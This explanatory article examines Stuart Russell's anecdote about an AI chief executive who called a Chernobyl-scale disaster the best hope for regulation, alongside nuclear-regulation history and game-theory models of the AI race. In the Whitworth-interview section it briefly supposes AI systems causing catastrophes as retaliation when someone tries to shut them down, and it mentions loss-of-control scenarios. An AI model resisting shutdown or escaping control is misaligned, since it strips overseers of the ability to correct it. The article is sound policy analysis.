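# Stuart Russell's account of an AI chief executive who expected regulation only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster

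## What Russell said, from September 2025 to July 2026

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said several times since September 2025 that the head of a leading AI company expects governments to regulate artificial intelligence seriously only after a disaster the size of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Russell says the executive also called such a disaster the best case, because the alternative was worse. He has not named the executive or said which companies he counts as leading, though he plainly means the few that build the most capable AI systems.

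Russell has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since 1986 and co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. He directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping AI systems under human control, and he is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to SCAI's *Stuart RUSSELL* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website, he also worked with the United Nations on a seismic monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

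The best-known version of the story comes from *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an episode of Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary Of A CEO released on 4 December 2025. Bartlett, who had evidently heard the story already, asked about a conversation in which someone had told Russell that people would need a catastrophe to wake them up. Russell replied that he had been talking to the chief executive of a leading AI company, who "sees two possibilities as do I". One was a "small scale disaster of the same scale as Chernobyl", which would wake people up and get governments to regulate. In the other, "we just lose control altogether", meaning that people could no longer correct or stop the AI systems they had built. Russell said of the executive, "He's talked to the governments and they won't do it", so the executive saw the Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case.

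Russell did not say which governments these were. He also did not say whether officials had refused outright or whether the executive had drawn his own conclusion from vaguer answers.

The Chernobyl disaster began on 26 April 1986, when a reactor at the power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Russell told Bartlett that it killed "a fair number of people directly" and perhaps tens of thousands indirectly through radiation, and that recent estimates put the cost above a trillion dollars. Researchers have long disputed the death toll, and his figure is well above the best-known official one. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected in 2005 that up to about 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Estimates in the tens of thousands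 also count people across Europe who received small doses, and assume that even these doses cause some cancers. The Forum put the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades, and Russell gave no source for his trillion-dollar figure. Because estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of ten or more, people could easily disagree about whether a future event was on the scale of Chernobyl.

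Bartlett at first took Russell to mean a nuclear disaster. Russell corrected him, saying that someone might misuse an AI system to engineer a pandemic, or that an AI system might itself crash the financial or communication systems. Later in the episode, they talked about how much of ordinary life, from air travel to water supplies, now relies on the internet. Russell then described a "medium-sized catastrophe" in which AI systems shut down the services that people depend on.

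He gave a longer list that same month to the journalist Damian Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, a newspaper interview. It had four scenarios:

- a co-ordinated trading attack on financial markets that sets off a global recession
- cyberattacks that bring down global communication systems
- a war or civil conflict that starts because AI has influenced people's opinions
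- a small engineered pandemic

Russell said people could use AI to start any of these, or AI systems could start them as a "retaliatory warning to humanity" when someone tried to shut them down. He thought each might kill thousands or millions of people, directly or through economic collapse, and cost from several hundred billion dollars to trillions.

The lower end of that range fits Chernobyl reasonably well, but the upper end, millions of deaths, is far more than the tens of thousands that Russell himself attributes to the accident, so he uses "Chernobyl-scale" for events of very different sizes. The scenarios also differ in how advanced the AI has to be. Whitworth links the disaster to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the full range of mental tasks. A person who used an AI tool to help make a pathogen would not need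 AGI, but a system that retaliated against its own shutdown would have to be much more capable and independent than a tool.

The anecdote is vaguest about what governments would do after the disaster. In the Diary of a CEO transcript, Russell's sentence breaks off before he says what they would require of AI systems. Elsewhere in the episode, he said that regulation is effective if a company that complies with it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. His model is nuclear licensing, in which a plant's operator must show, through a mathematical analysis of components, back-ups and operating procedures, that the yearly chance of a meltdown is below a fixed limit, which Russell put at one in a million. For human extinction, he proposed a limit of one in 100 million per year. That is lower than the one in ten million chance of a meltdown that the best nuclear plants achieve, but higher than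 his rough estimate for extinction by a giant asteroid, between one in 500 million and one in a billion.

Russell compared this limit with AI executives' estimates, which run to 25%, and concluded that the systems must become millions of times safer. The comparison is loose because the 25% is not a yearly rate. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 2.5% a year, still some 2.5 million times the limit. He gave Whitworth a smaller multiple, between 100,000 and a million, and told Bartlett that the executives' 25% is only a guess.

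The kind of rule matters more here than the exact factor. Russell wants companies to prove that a system is safe before they go ahead, and he reported that they say they do not know how. Without a disaster, governments seem much more likely to refuse a rule like this than to refuse every rule. Russell does not make clear in his tellings whether the executive meant this kind of rule or all regulation.

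### The other tellings

Russell probably told the story before the December podcast. Daniel Faggella, who heads the research firm Emerj and hosts two podcasts on AI, released a conversation with Russell on 12 September 2025 as The Trajectory's *Stuart Russell* (2025), part of a series on governing AGI. He ran it again on 27 September on his other show, The AI in Business Podcast (2025). A machine-made summary of the rebroadcast, The AI in Business Podcast's *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), contains the earliest dated version of the remark. The speaker had "recently" talked to one of the founders of the AI companies, who told him that "his best-case scenario is that we have a Chernobyl-sized disaster". According to the summary, the government would then take the matter seriously, which governments were not doing at the time.

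This is the weakest of the texts. The summary doesn't name the speakers it quotes, and the line is attributed to Russell because it closely matches what he said later. If the line is his, he spoke with the executive before mid-September 2025. He may well have told the story before then.

The Trajectory lists enforceable "red lines" among the themes of the September conversation, and the summary names four: AI systems must not copy themselves, break into other systems, impersonate humans, or improve their own capabilities without human oversight. Russell wanted countries to begin with principles they could all accept, such as a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and to work towards an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

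The interview with Whitworth, also from December 2025, has the fullest statement of the executive's reasoning. He said that AI companies are in an arms race that no single company can leave, and that only government can stop it, by insisting on effective regulation. In Russell's words, "he doesn't think that's going to happen unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster", which the executive considers "the best we can hope for". Russell added that such a disaster would not be pleasant but was "the only way we're going to get the regulation", and that without regulation the world was heading for a much bigger disaster, which Whitworth explains would be the end of humanity.

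In February 2026, while in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, Russell told the news agency AFP that governments which let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were guilty of a total dereliction of duty (Fortune, 2026). He told the anecdote that month at a separate event in the city, organised by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell said that the leading chief executives admit in private to enormous risks, and that one of them had called the scenarios "so grim that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster". He explained, "Because that would get governments to regulate." He used the story to press governments to act before any disaster, asking them to look at the risks and decide what level of each they would accept.

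The latest of these accounts is from July 2026, when Russell spoke to Nils Gilman on the Futurology podcast. Nathan Gardels quotes the passage in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Russell first said that chief executives who publicly call for a halt are signalling to government that it should broker an agreement among them or impose control. He then said of one executive: "They don't think that's going to happen until there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster." The executive "sees that as the best-case scenario", because the alternative is that government stays out and "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" happens later.

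The core of the story barely changed over ten months. Every version includes Chernobyl and the idea that such a disaster would be the best case because governments would respond to it. The worse outcome varies more. It is a complete loss of control in one version and the end of humanity in another, while the "perhaps irreversible" of July 2026 is milder than either. Russell says only on The Diary of a CEO that the executive had talked to governments himself. That detail matters a good deal because it would turn a general suspicion about politicians into a report from someone who had asked them, but it rests on a single sentence in one interview.

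### Prediction, ranking and wish

People who repeat the story often conflate three claims. The first is a prediction that governments will not regulate AI seriously without a disaster. The second is that a Chernobyl-scale disaster is the better of two possible outcomes. The third is a wish for that disaster to happen.

Russell's words support the prediction, but it combines two claims, and not all of his accounts include both. The first is that governments won't regulate without a disaster, which he expressed with "unless" in the Whitworth interview and "until" on Futurology. The second is that a disaster would get governments to regulate, which he said in New Delhi. On The Diary of a CEO he said something close to both. Evidence on one claim doesn't settle the other, because governments might regulate without a disaster if voters demand it, or they might go through a disaster and still do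 little.

It is also unclear whether Russell shares the prediction. By saying "As do I", he accepted the same two possibilities, and "the only way we're going to get the regulation" sounds like outright agreement, but he said it straight after describing the executive's view and may still have been paraphrasing. The rest of the Diary of a CEO interview suggests that he does not share it. Russell recalled that governments had listened in 2023, after leading researchers and executives signed public statements about the danger. Britain dropped its view that AI needed no regulation and called an international summit, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI presents catastrophic risks. He blamed the later retreat on the industry's money and on the argument that America must beat China, but said he had grown somewhat more optimistic since February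 2025. He told listeners to contact their representatives and said, "I think governments will listen."

Russell would have little reason to give that advice if he were convinced that only a catastrophe could lead to regulation. The 2023 declaration was not regulation, so it does not refute the executive's prediction, but Russell seems to think public pressure could still prove it wrong. The Diary Of A CEO went further than he did when it advertised the episode with the claim that "only a nuclear-level AI catastrophe will wake us up".

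The ranking has the firmest support of the three, since some form of "best case" or "the best we can hope for" appears in every telling. It can sound perverse because it leaves out regulation without any disaster, which would obviously be better. The executive omits that option because he has already predicted that it will not happen. If that prediction is wrong, a Chernobyl-scale disaster is still better than human extinction, but it is no longer the best case. The ranking also depends on his prediction that governments would regulate after such a disaster. If they did not, people would suffer the smaller catastrophe and remain on course for the larger one.

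Nothing in Russell's tellings supports the claim that the executive wished for a disaster. The closest phrase is "the best we can hope for", which ordinarily means a poor outcome that beats the alternatives, and Russell immediately adds that the disaster would not be pleasant. He never says that the disaster should come soon, or that the executive thought so, though a listener might infer that if a disaster is the only road to safety, then perhaps the sooner it comes the better. In the Whitworth interview, he says that the executive is worried about a Chernobyl-level event, and that chief executives who tried to slow down or leave the race would "just get replaced".

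## The unnamed executive and the reliability of the story

Russell has disclosed very little about the executive beyond that he is a man, runs a leading AI company, and has talked to governments about regulation. Russell told Whitworth, "I won't say which one." The contact with governments hardly helps identify him, because heads of AI companies meet ministers and officials all the time. The number of candidates is also unclear. On The Diary Of A CEO, Bartlett consulted a list of AGI forecasts from the "top 10 AI CEOs", but Russell has never said which of them he would count as leading.

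Web and news searches as of early December 2026 found no executive or company that has confirmed or denied the remark, and no reporter who has attributed it to anyone. They could have missed a denial deep in a long interview. The silence is weak evidence, because Russell has accused nobody by name, so nobody has had to answer him, and an executive who denied the remark would mostly draw attention to himself.

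### Clues in Russell's asides

Russell has made a few passing remarks that people could use to guess the executive's name. One concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. While telling Bartlett that the chief executives know the danger and feel unable to leave the race, Russell began a sentence about "all the ones I've spoken to", broke off to say "I haven't spoken to Sam Altman about this", and went on to what Altman had said in public. "This" most naturally means the risk of extinction and the pressure to stay in the race. The Chernobyl remark was on a similar subject, so the aside is weak evidence that Altman was not the source. But Russell was speaking off the cuff, and he could have discussed regulation with Altman without thinking of that conversation here.

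In another aside, Russell told Whitworth that he had "not talked to Elon for years" and didn't know how Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, had "ended up in the place that he ended up in", meaning in the race. This would rule Musk out only if the executive spoke to Russell recently. The evidence for that is the word "recently" in the machine-made summary of The AI in Business Podcast, which is garbled at that point. The line before it contains the phrase "the founders of the foundation", possibly a mishearing of something about the founders of companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. That might suggest that the executive founded the company he runs. But the passage reads as if two people are talking, and "founders" may be the host's word rather than Russell's.

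The third aside comes from New Delhi in February 2026. According to NDTV, Russell said that chief executives tell him in private, "I wish I could stop", and that "the one person who said it publicly" was Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He then said that "the other CEOs" had told him much the same privately, and that "one of them" had made the Chernobyl remark. Read strictly, "one of them" excludes Amodei, but Russell was speaking aloud and may have used "them" loosely for all the leading chief executives, whom he had just mentioned. Amodei could also have been blunter in private than in public.

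Even if each of the three asides did exclude the man it mentions, together they would not identify the executive, because Russell has never said who else is in the group. He also made each aside while talking about something else, and a speaker who is keeping a name secret has no reason to make such remarks precise.

### The account as testimony

Everything publicly known about the remark comes from Russell. He has not produced a recording or note of the conversation, given its date, or mentioned anyone else who was present. Since he won't name the executive, reporters can't ask the man whether Russell understood him correctly.

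Still, there are decent reasons to believe a conversation like this took place. Russell knows many of the people who run these companies, and he has a long-established professional reputation to lose. He also tells the story on popular podcasts and at large events, so the executive, or colleagues who had heard him talk this way, might well hear it. Anyone who thought Russell had made it up could anonymously tell a journalist.

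However, Russell campaigns for regulation, and the story helps his case. People who tell a story for a purpose tend to make it more striking over time, though that is no reason to suspect him of inventing it. His accounts also don't convey the executive's tone, so "The best case is a Chernobyl" could be a considered forecast or the sort of grim joke people make after a frustrating conversation about politics.

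Russell has told the story publicly about six times, including in an October 2025 episode of the podcast For Humanity, *AI CEO Told Me Chernobyl-Level AI Event Might Be Our Only Hope*. The core is stable, which suggests that he has a settled memory of the conversation but doesn't show that the memory is accurate. Every telling comes from the same witness, so if Russell misunderstood the executive, or simplified the executive's words before first telling the story, every version would contain the same mistake.

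Readers can judge how closely Russell paraphrases by comparing his words with originals that are public. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction. Russell told Bartlett that the chief executives "all signed" it, and that it put AGI "at the same level as nuclear war and pandemics". Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did sign, but Musk did not. The signatories wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but they made no claim about how large the risk is. Russell also told Bartlett that Amodei puts the risk of extinction at up to 25%. Whitworth describes the same figure as the chance of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which could fall well short of extinction.

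In both cases Russell kept the gist and made it somewhat stronger. If he did the same with the private conversation, the executive probably did talk about Chernobyl and a best case but may have been less certain about what governments would do. He could have said "I doubt they'll do it in time" rather than "They won't do it".

Russell also moves between what he has heard and what he infers. In New Delhi he told the news agency AFP, as quoted by Bove (2026) in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, that each of the main chief executives, "I believe, wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone. "I believe" marks this as his own reading of them. Speaking to NDTV that same month, he presented much the same idea as something they say to him in private. The Chernobyl remark is more specific, and he has always presented it as something one man told him, so it is less likely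 to be an inference. But the reasoning around it about why no company can stop and what governments would do may be partly Russell's.

### What AI executives have said in public

The part of the story about the race fits well with what executives have said openly. They also claim to think the danger is real, both in the 2023 statement and in personal estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put the risk of human extinction as high as 20% and that Amodei gave the outlet his 25% figure in 2025.

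In a June 2026 report quoted by Philstar (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (work on the most advanced systems). It warned that if only one company stopped, rivals would race ahead. A real pause would need several companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic's warning is almost exactly the complaint that Russell attributes to the executive, that "any one of us can't pull out".

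Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, followed a week later with a memo calling for an international organisation to oversee AI. One of the organisation's goals would be to make co-ordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and Pachocki were among them. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also acknowledged that no company could risk stepping back alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's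 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that week that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable".

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, when he called for a slowdown, stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Altman replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Musk agreed as well. In February, Russell had described Amodei as the only chief executive who would say such things in public, but that was no longer true by September.

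Russell made a stronger claim in July 2026, in the conversation that Gardels quotes. He said that Amodei and Hassabis had both announced that year that they wanted to stop, but "will only stop if everyone else agrees to stop". He did not quote either man. In its June report, Anthropic said it wanted the option of a pause, which is milder than saying it wanted to stop. The public evidence about Hassabis is mostly about regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that he, Amodei and Altman broadly agreed on what rules AI needs.

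Russell also described Hassabis's view of the race in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Musk's lawsuit against Altman over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell as saying that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns, "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". This is again Russell's own account, so it doesn't independently confirm anything. It also doesn't identify the executive in the Chernobyl story, because the quoted testimony doesn't mention Chernobyl and Russell gave Hassabis as an example of someone holding a view that he had never heard anyone contradict.

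The public statements do make Russell's account somewhat more credible. He told interviewers in 2025 that chief executives felt trapped in the race and thought only governments could end it, and within a year several of them were saying nearly the same thing under their own names. It is quite believable that one of them said it to him in private.

These statements don't support the rest of the story, because no executive in them predicts that governments will act only after a disaster or calls a disaster the best case. If anything, the appeals to Washington suggest that the signatories see some chance of a response, although people sometimes ask for things they don't expect to get. The closest outside support for the pessimism comes from David Krueger, another AI researcher, in his evidence to Canadian MPs. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the chief executives "desperate"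 for something to "step in and defuse the race", and said that they generally don't believe this is possible. That resembles the mood of Russell's executive, but Krueger was describing the whole group and did not mention Chernobyl.

### How the story changed as others repeated it

NDTV's report on the New Delhi event contains three versions of the claim. In the quotation, Russell attributes the best-case remark to one chief executive. In the opening paragraph, the reporter attributes to Russell himself the view that a Chernobyl-scale disaster is "the only way" to jolt world leaders into acting. According to the AI-generated summary at the top, Russell said only that a disaster "might prompt" regulation. A reader who stopped after the first few lines would not learn that an executive was involved.

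Other outlets also attributed the executive's view to Russell. Madhyamam Online's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* did so in its headline, and changed the single executive to "some executives". Gardels quotes Russell accurately but ends his essay by hoping that "Russell is wrong that only a disaster can save us". Russell is partly responsible for this, because he often moves from the executive's reasoning to his own without saying so. But he also tells audiences that public pressure can work, which writers omit when they present him as the one who has given up on governments.

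The plural distorts the evidence more. It also appears in the machine-made summary of the AI in Business episode, where "unnamed founders" describe a Chernobyl-level disaster as their best case, although Russell mentions only one person in the quotation further down the same page. "Some executives" suggests that Russell has noticed a pattern across the industry, and a reader could easily mistake that for the corroboration the story lacks.

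For Humanity's title changes the best case to "our only hope" and uses quotation marks to attribute the phrase to Russell. He may have said it on the show, and he told Whitworth something similar. But the executive was ranking bad outcomes, and "only hope" makes the disaster sound like something to look forward to.

People could also confuse the story with a separate report from March 2026. In *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, Tangermann relays The Economist's reporting that AI leaders fear a catastrophe that would turn the public against their technology, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. Tangermann also quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who compared the danger to the Hindenburg disaster of 1937, after which airships were "a dead technology". These leaders fear what a disaster would do to their industry, whereas Russell's executive was comparing a disaster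 with a complete loss of control over AI. He could share their worry and still think the disaster the lesser evil.

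## Would a disaster bring regulation?

Russell has never laid out the executive's reasoning as a formal argument, but the different tellings fit together into five steps:

1. No AI company can stop alone, because its rivals would carry on.
2. Only governments can make all the companies stop.
3. Governments will not act on warnings.
4. A visible disaster would make them act.
5. Without such a disaster, the companies carry on until a larger and perhaps irreversible one happens.

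A Chernobyl-scale disaster is the best case only if all five are true.

### Why no company stops alone

Game theorists would call the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had co-operated. Suppose there are only two AI companies, and each can pause or race. The table below uses made-up numbers and lists company A's payoff before company B's.

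| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Promising to pause doesn't help much, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

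A government can change the payoffs. If it takes 2 points from any company that races, A gets 2 by racing while B pauses and nothing by racing while B races, so A does better by pausing in both cases. But the penalty has to reach both companies. If a government could punish only A, B would win the race, and this worry underlies the argument that America must beat China. Stopping everyone therefore takes several governments acting together, or one government whose companies are so far ahead that it can slow them down without losing the lead.

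### What followed the nuclear accidents

The response to Chernobyl gives the executive's prediction some support. Five months after the accident, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident whose radiation might cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* sets up a way for states to ask each other for help, though each state decides whether it can give any. Negotiators finished both in four months, which was unprecedented according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

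However, these treaties deal with what happens after an accident. Neither tells anyone how to build or run a reactor safely.

The companies that run reactors responded too, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989 because, as WANO puts it, Chernobyl had shown that "an event at one plant impacted every plant". Its members share operating experience and review one another's plants, but WANO is an industry body, not a regulator.

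Governments adopted the treaty closest to what Russell wants for AI, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in June 1994. It took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after the Chernobyl accident. Jankowitsch and Flakus explain in *International convention on nuclear safety* that it obliges each country to license its nuclear plants, to forbid anyone to run one without a licence, and to assess a plant's safety before construction and throughout its life. The treaty relies on encouragement to get countries to comply. Countries report on their own progress about every three years and answer questions from other countries, but each state remains responsible for safety. Chernobyl was one cause of the treaty. Another was the condition of ageing reactors in the former Soviet bloc, which the collapse of communism was exposing when work on the treaty began in 1991.

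The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania fits the executive's prediction less well. On 28 March 1979 one of the plant's reactors partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found no detectable health effects. Yet the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident had "the greatest impact on nuclear regulation of any single event in history". According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the agency tightened its requirements for plant design, overhauled operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself, and WANO later modelled many of its programmes on the institute's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*.

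An accident that apparently killed nobody thus transformed American regulation, which suggests that the executive may have overestimated how severe a disaster would have to be. The history of international rules fits his view better. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a binding treaty on nuclear accidents, but the IAEA's members settled for voluntary guidelines, which appeared in 1984 and 1985. They agreed to treaties only after Chernobyl.

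The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to reforms of national regulatory systems that already existed. The United States had licensed commercial reactors since the 1950s, and the Soviet Union had a state safety regulator by 1986. Before Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had begun placing resident inspectors at plants under a programme first authorised in 1977. It had also published the first full-scale study of the probability of reactor accidents, and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant had prompted work on new fire rules. When the accident happened, officials knew who ran every reactor and had the legal power to order changes. The United States had no comparable licensing agency for AI when Russell first told his story, so after an AI disaster its politicians would have to create one while dealing with the damage.

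This history also counts against the claim that governments will not act on warnings. Before there had been any accident on the scale of Chernobyl, they already required nuclear plants to have licences, although officials who had seen what happened at Hiroshima were easily persuaded that the technology was dangerous.

The comparison calls for caution for other reasons too. Everyone knew which reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, but if a war began because AI had influenced people's opinions, which is one of Russell's scenarios, people would probably argue for years about whether AI was to blame. Governments might also respond with something other than careful licensing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the nuclear accidents fuelled successful anti-nuclear movements, including in countries where no accident had happened. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) points out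 that nuclear regulators could learn from each accident, whereas people who had lost control of a powerful AI might get no second chance, which is why the executive prefers the smaller disaster.

### Why a warning shot might not slow the race

Reactor operators co-operated after Chernobyl because an accident at one plant hurt them all. A catastrophe would hurt all AI companies too, but Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised in May 2026) that they would race anyway, because they are also competing for a prize that only the winner gets. Tan is arguing against the hope that a "warning shot", a harmful AI event well short of human extinction, would persuade them to stop racing.

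Tan models two players who are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *p* the probability that it is safe, and *D* the loss that each player suffers if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first can expect

*pV* − *I* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The player who comes second wins nothing but still suffers from any catastrophe, and so can expect

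−(1 − *p*)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose the AGI is worth 100, costs 40 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. The table shows what happens if a warning shot doubles everyone's estimate of the cost of a catastrophe.

| | *D* = 500 | *D* = 1,000 |
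|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff from deploying first | −60 | −160 |
| Expected payoff from coming second | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 40 | 40 |
| Value above which a player deploys | 50 | 50 |
| Value above which deploying is worth the risk | 175 | 300 |

Deploying is a terrible bet in both columns, but coming second is worse by 40, so the player deploys. Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 50 to 175 before the warning shot and from 50 to 300 afterwards, when both players are more frightened but still don't wait.

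A warning shot can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 78% chance. Going first also prevents the rival from deploying a riskier system, and the benefit of that grows with *D*. The value above which the player deploys falls from 50 to 37.5 when *D* is 500, and to 25 when *D* is 1,000.

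The result depends on the strong assumptions that there are only two players, both care only about expected value, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally. Tan argues that the cancellation would still hold with more players, but leaves unequal losses for later work. The crucial assumption is that somebody will deploy, so the comparison leaves out the possibility that both players hold back and no catastrophe happens.

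The prisoner's dilemma does include that possibility, and there the shared harm doesn't cancel. Subtracting 2 from the two companies' payoffs wherever at least one races represents a greater fear of catastrophe. A company that races alone then gets 2, less than the 3 it gets from a joint pause, so neither wants to break the pause. They could still both keep racing, because a company that paused alone would get −1, while each gets 0 if both race. But each would pause if it thought the other was more likely to pause than to race, and a disaster might well change what they expect of each other.

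Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found, in a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation, that mutual restraint can last once the harm from AI going wrong exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan answers that they modelled players who had not yet begun to race, whereas players already racing assume the other will speed up. That may be too pessimistic about the AI companies, several of which have asked for ways to slow down together.

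A disaster could affect even Tan's players if it lowered *p*. Tan assumes that it would raise their estimate of *D*, but it might also convince them that their systems are less safe than they thought. If *p* fell from 80% to 50%, the value above which they deploy would rise from 50 to 80, so they would still deploy an AGI worth 100 but not one worth 70.

Tan makes an exception for warning shots that lead to new rules about who pays and who profits. Under one proposal, a company would have to deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI, and would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the company that goes first risks the deposit, so this cost does not cancel out. In the example, a deposit of 200 would raise the threshold value for deploying from 50 to 100. Tan's equation treats the deposit as lost only if the AGI turns out to be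 unsafe. Giving the second player a quarter of the prize would have the same effect as the deposit. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make a company fully weigh the harm to both players. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits would still help.

Nuclear law is an awkward precedent for this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States addressed liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, more than two decades before Three Mile Island. But the act caps what the industry has to pay, while Tan's remedy works better the more a company stands to lose.

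The executive told Russell that a disaster would get governments to regulate, not that it would scare companies into slowing down, so none of this contradicts him as directly as it might seem to. Tan recommends rules that make unsafe deployment expensive. But Tan's players are countries, mainly the United States and China, and a government that is afraid of coming second may refuse to restrain its companies after a disaster, for the same reason that a company won't restrain itself.

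### Is an early disaster better than a late one?

The executive's ranking raises the separate question of whether a disaster would be worth having even if it brought regulation. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer an argument that an early failure can be better than a late one. Their argument doesn't depend on how governments respond.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death. They then apply the same reasoning to AI, with four premises:

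1. A safety failure will happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not try to make AI safe. They know how implausible this sounds, and present it as a puzzle for anyone who wants to identify the false premise.

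Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists say failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The researchers answer that safety always depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, unlike destruction. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, they argue, a temporary lapse would eventually be disastrous.

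Another reply is to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. They think mitigation faces the same obstacles and might also delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, could make a fall both less likely and less harmful.

The reply most relevant to the executive is that we should look beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. We clearly should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. Likewise, if AI is going to destroy humanity anyway, an earlier disaster just adds to the deaths. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the calculation changes if the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

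That is more or less what the executive says about governments. The climber's early fall is better because it ends her climb, but a Chernobyl-scale disaster would not end AI development unless somebody stopped it. So the argument can't support his ranking unless it also relies on his prediction that governments would regulate after such a disaster.

A disaster could also be too small to change anything. Cappelen and colleagues use a climbing analogy to raise the possibility that people would learn little from a mild first failure, while a worse one would end all climbing for good. They call this worry somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive answer to it. Nobody can choose the size of a disaster, but the executive's plan works only if it is big enough to move governments and small enough for people to recover from.

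The regulation Russell wants is also quite unlike chalk. A licensing rule would keep the climber on the ground until she showed that she could finish the climb. Someone could accept that an early fall is better than a late one and still much prefer such a rule.

### Preparing for a disaster in advance

Whether or not the executive is right, governments could prepare their response to a disaster now. The Chernobyl treaties suggest that such preparation helps. The IAEA already had voluntary guidelines, which its members had thought might later serve as a basis for a treaty, and these probably helped the negotiators finish in four months.

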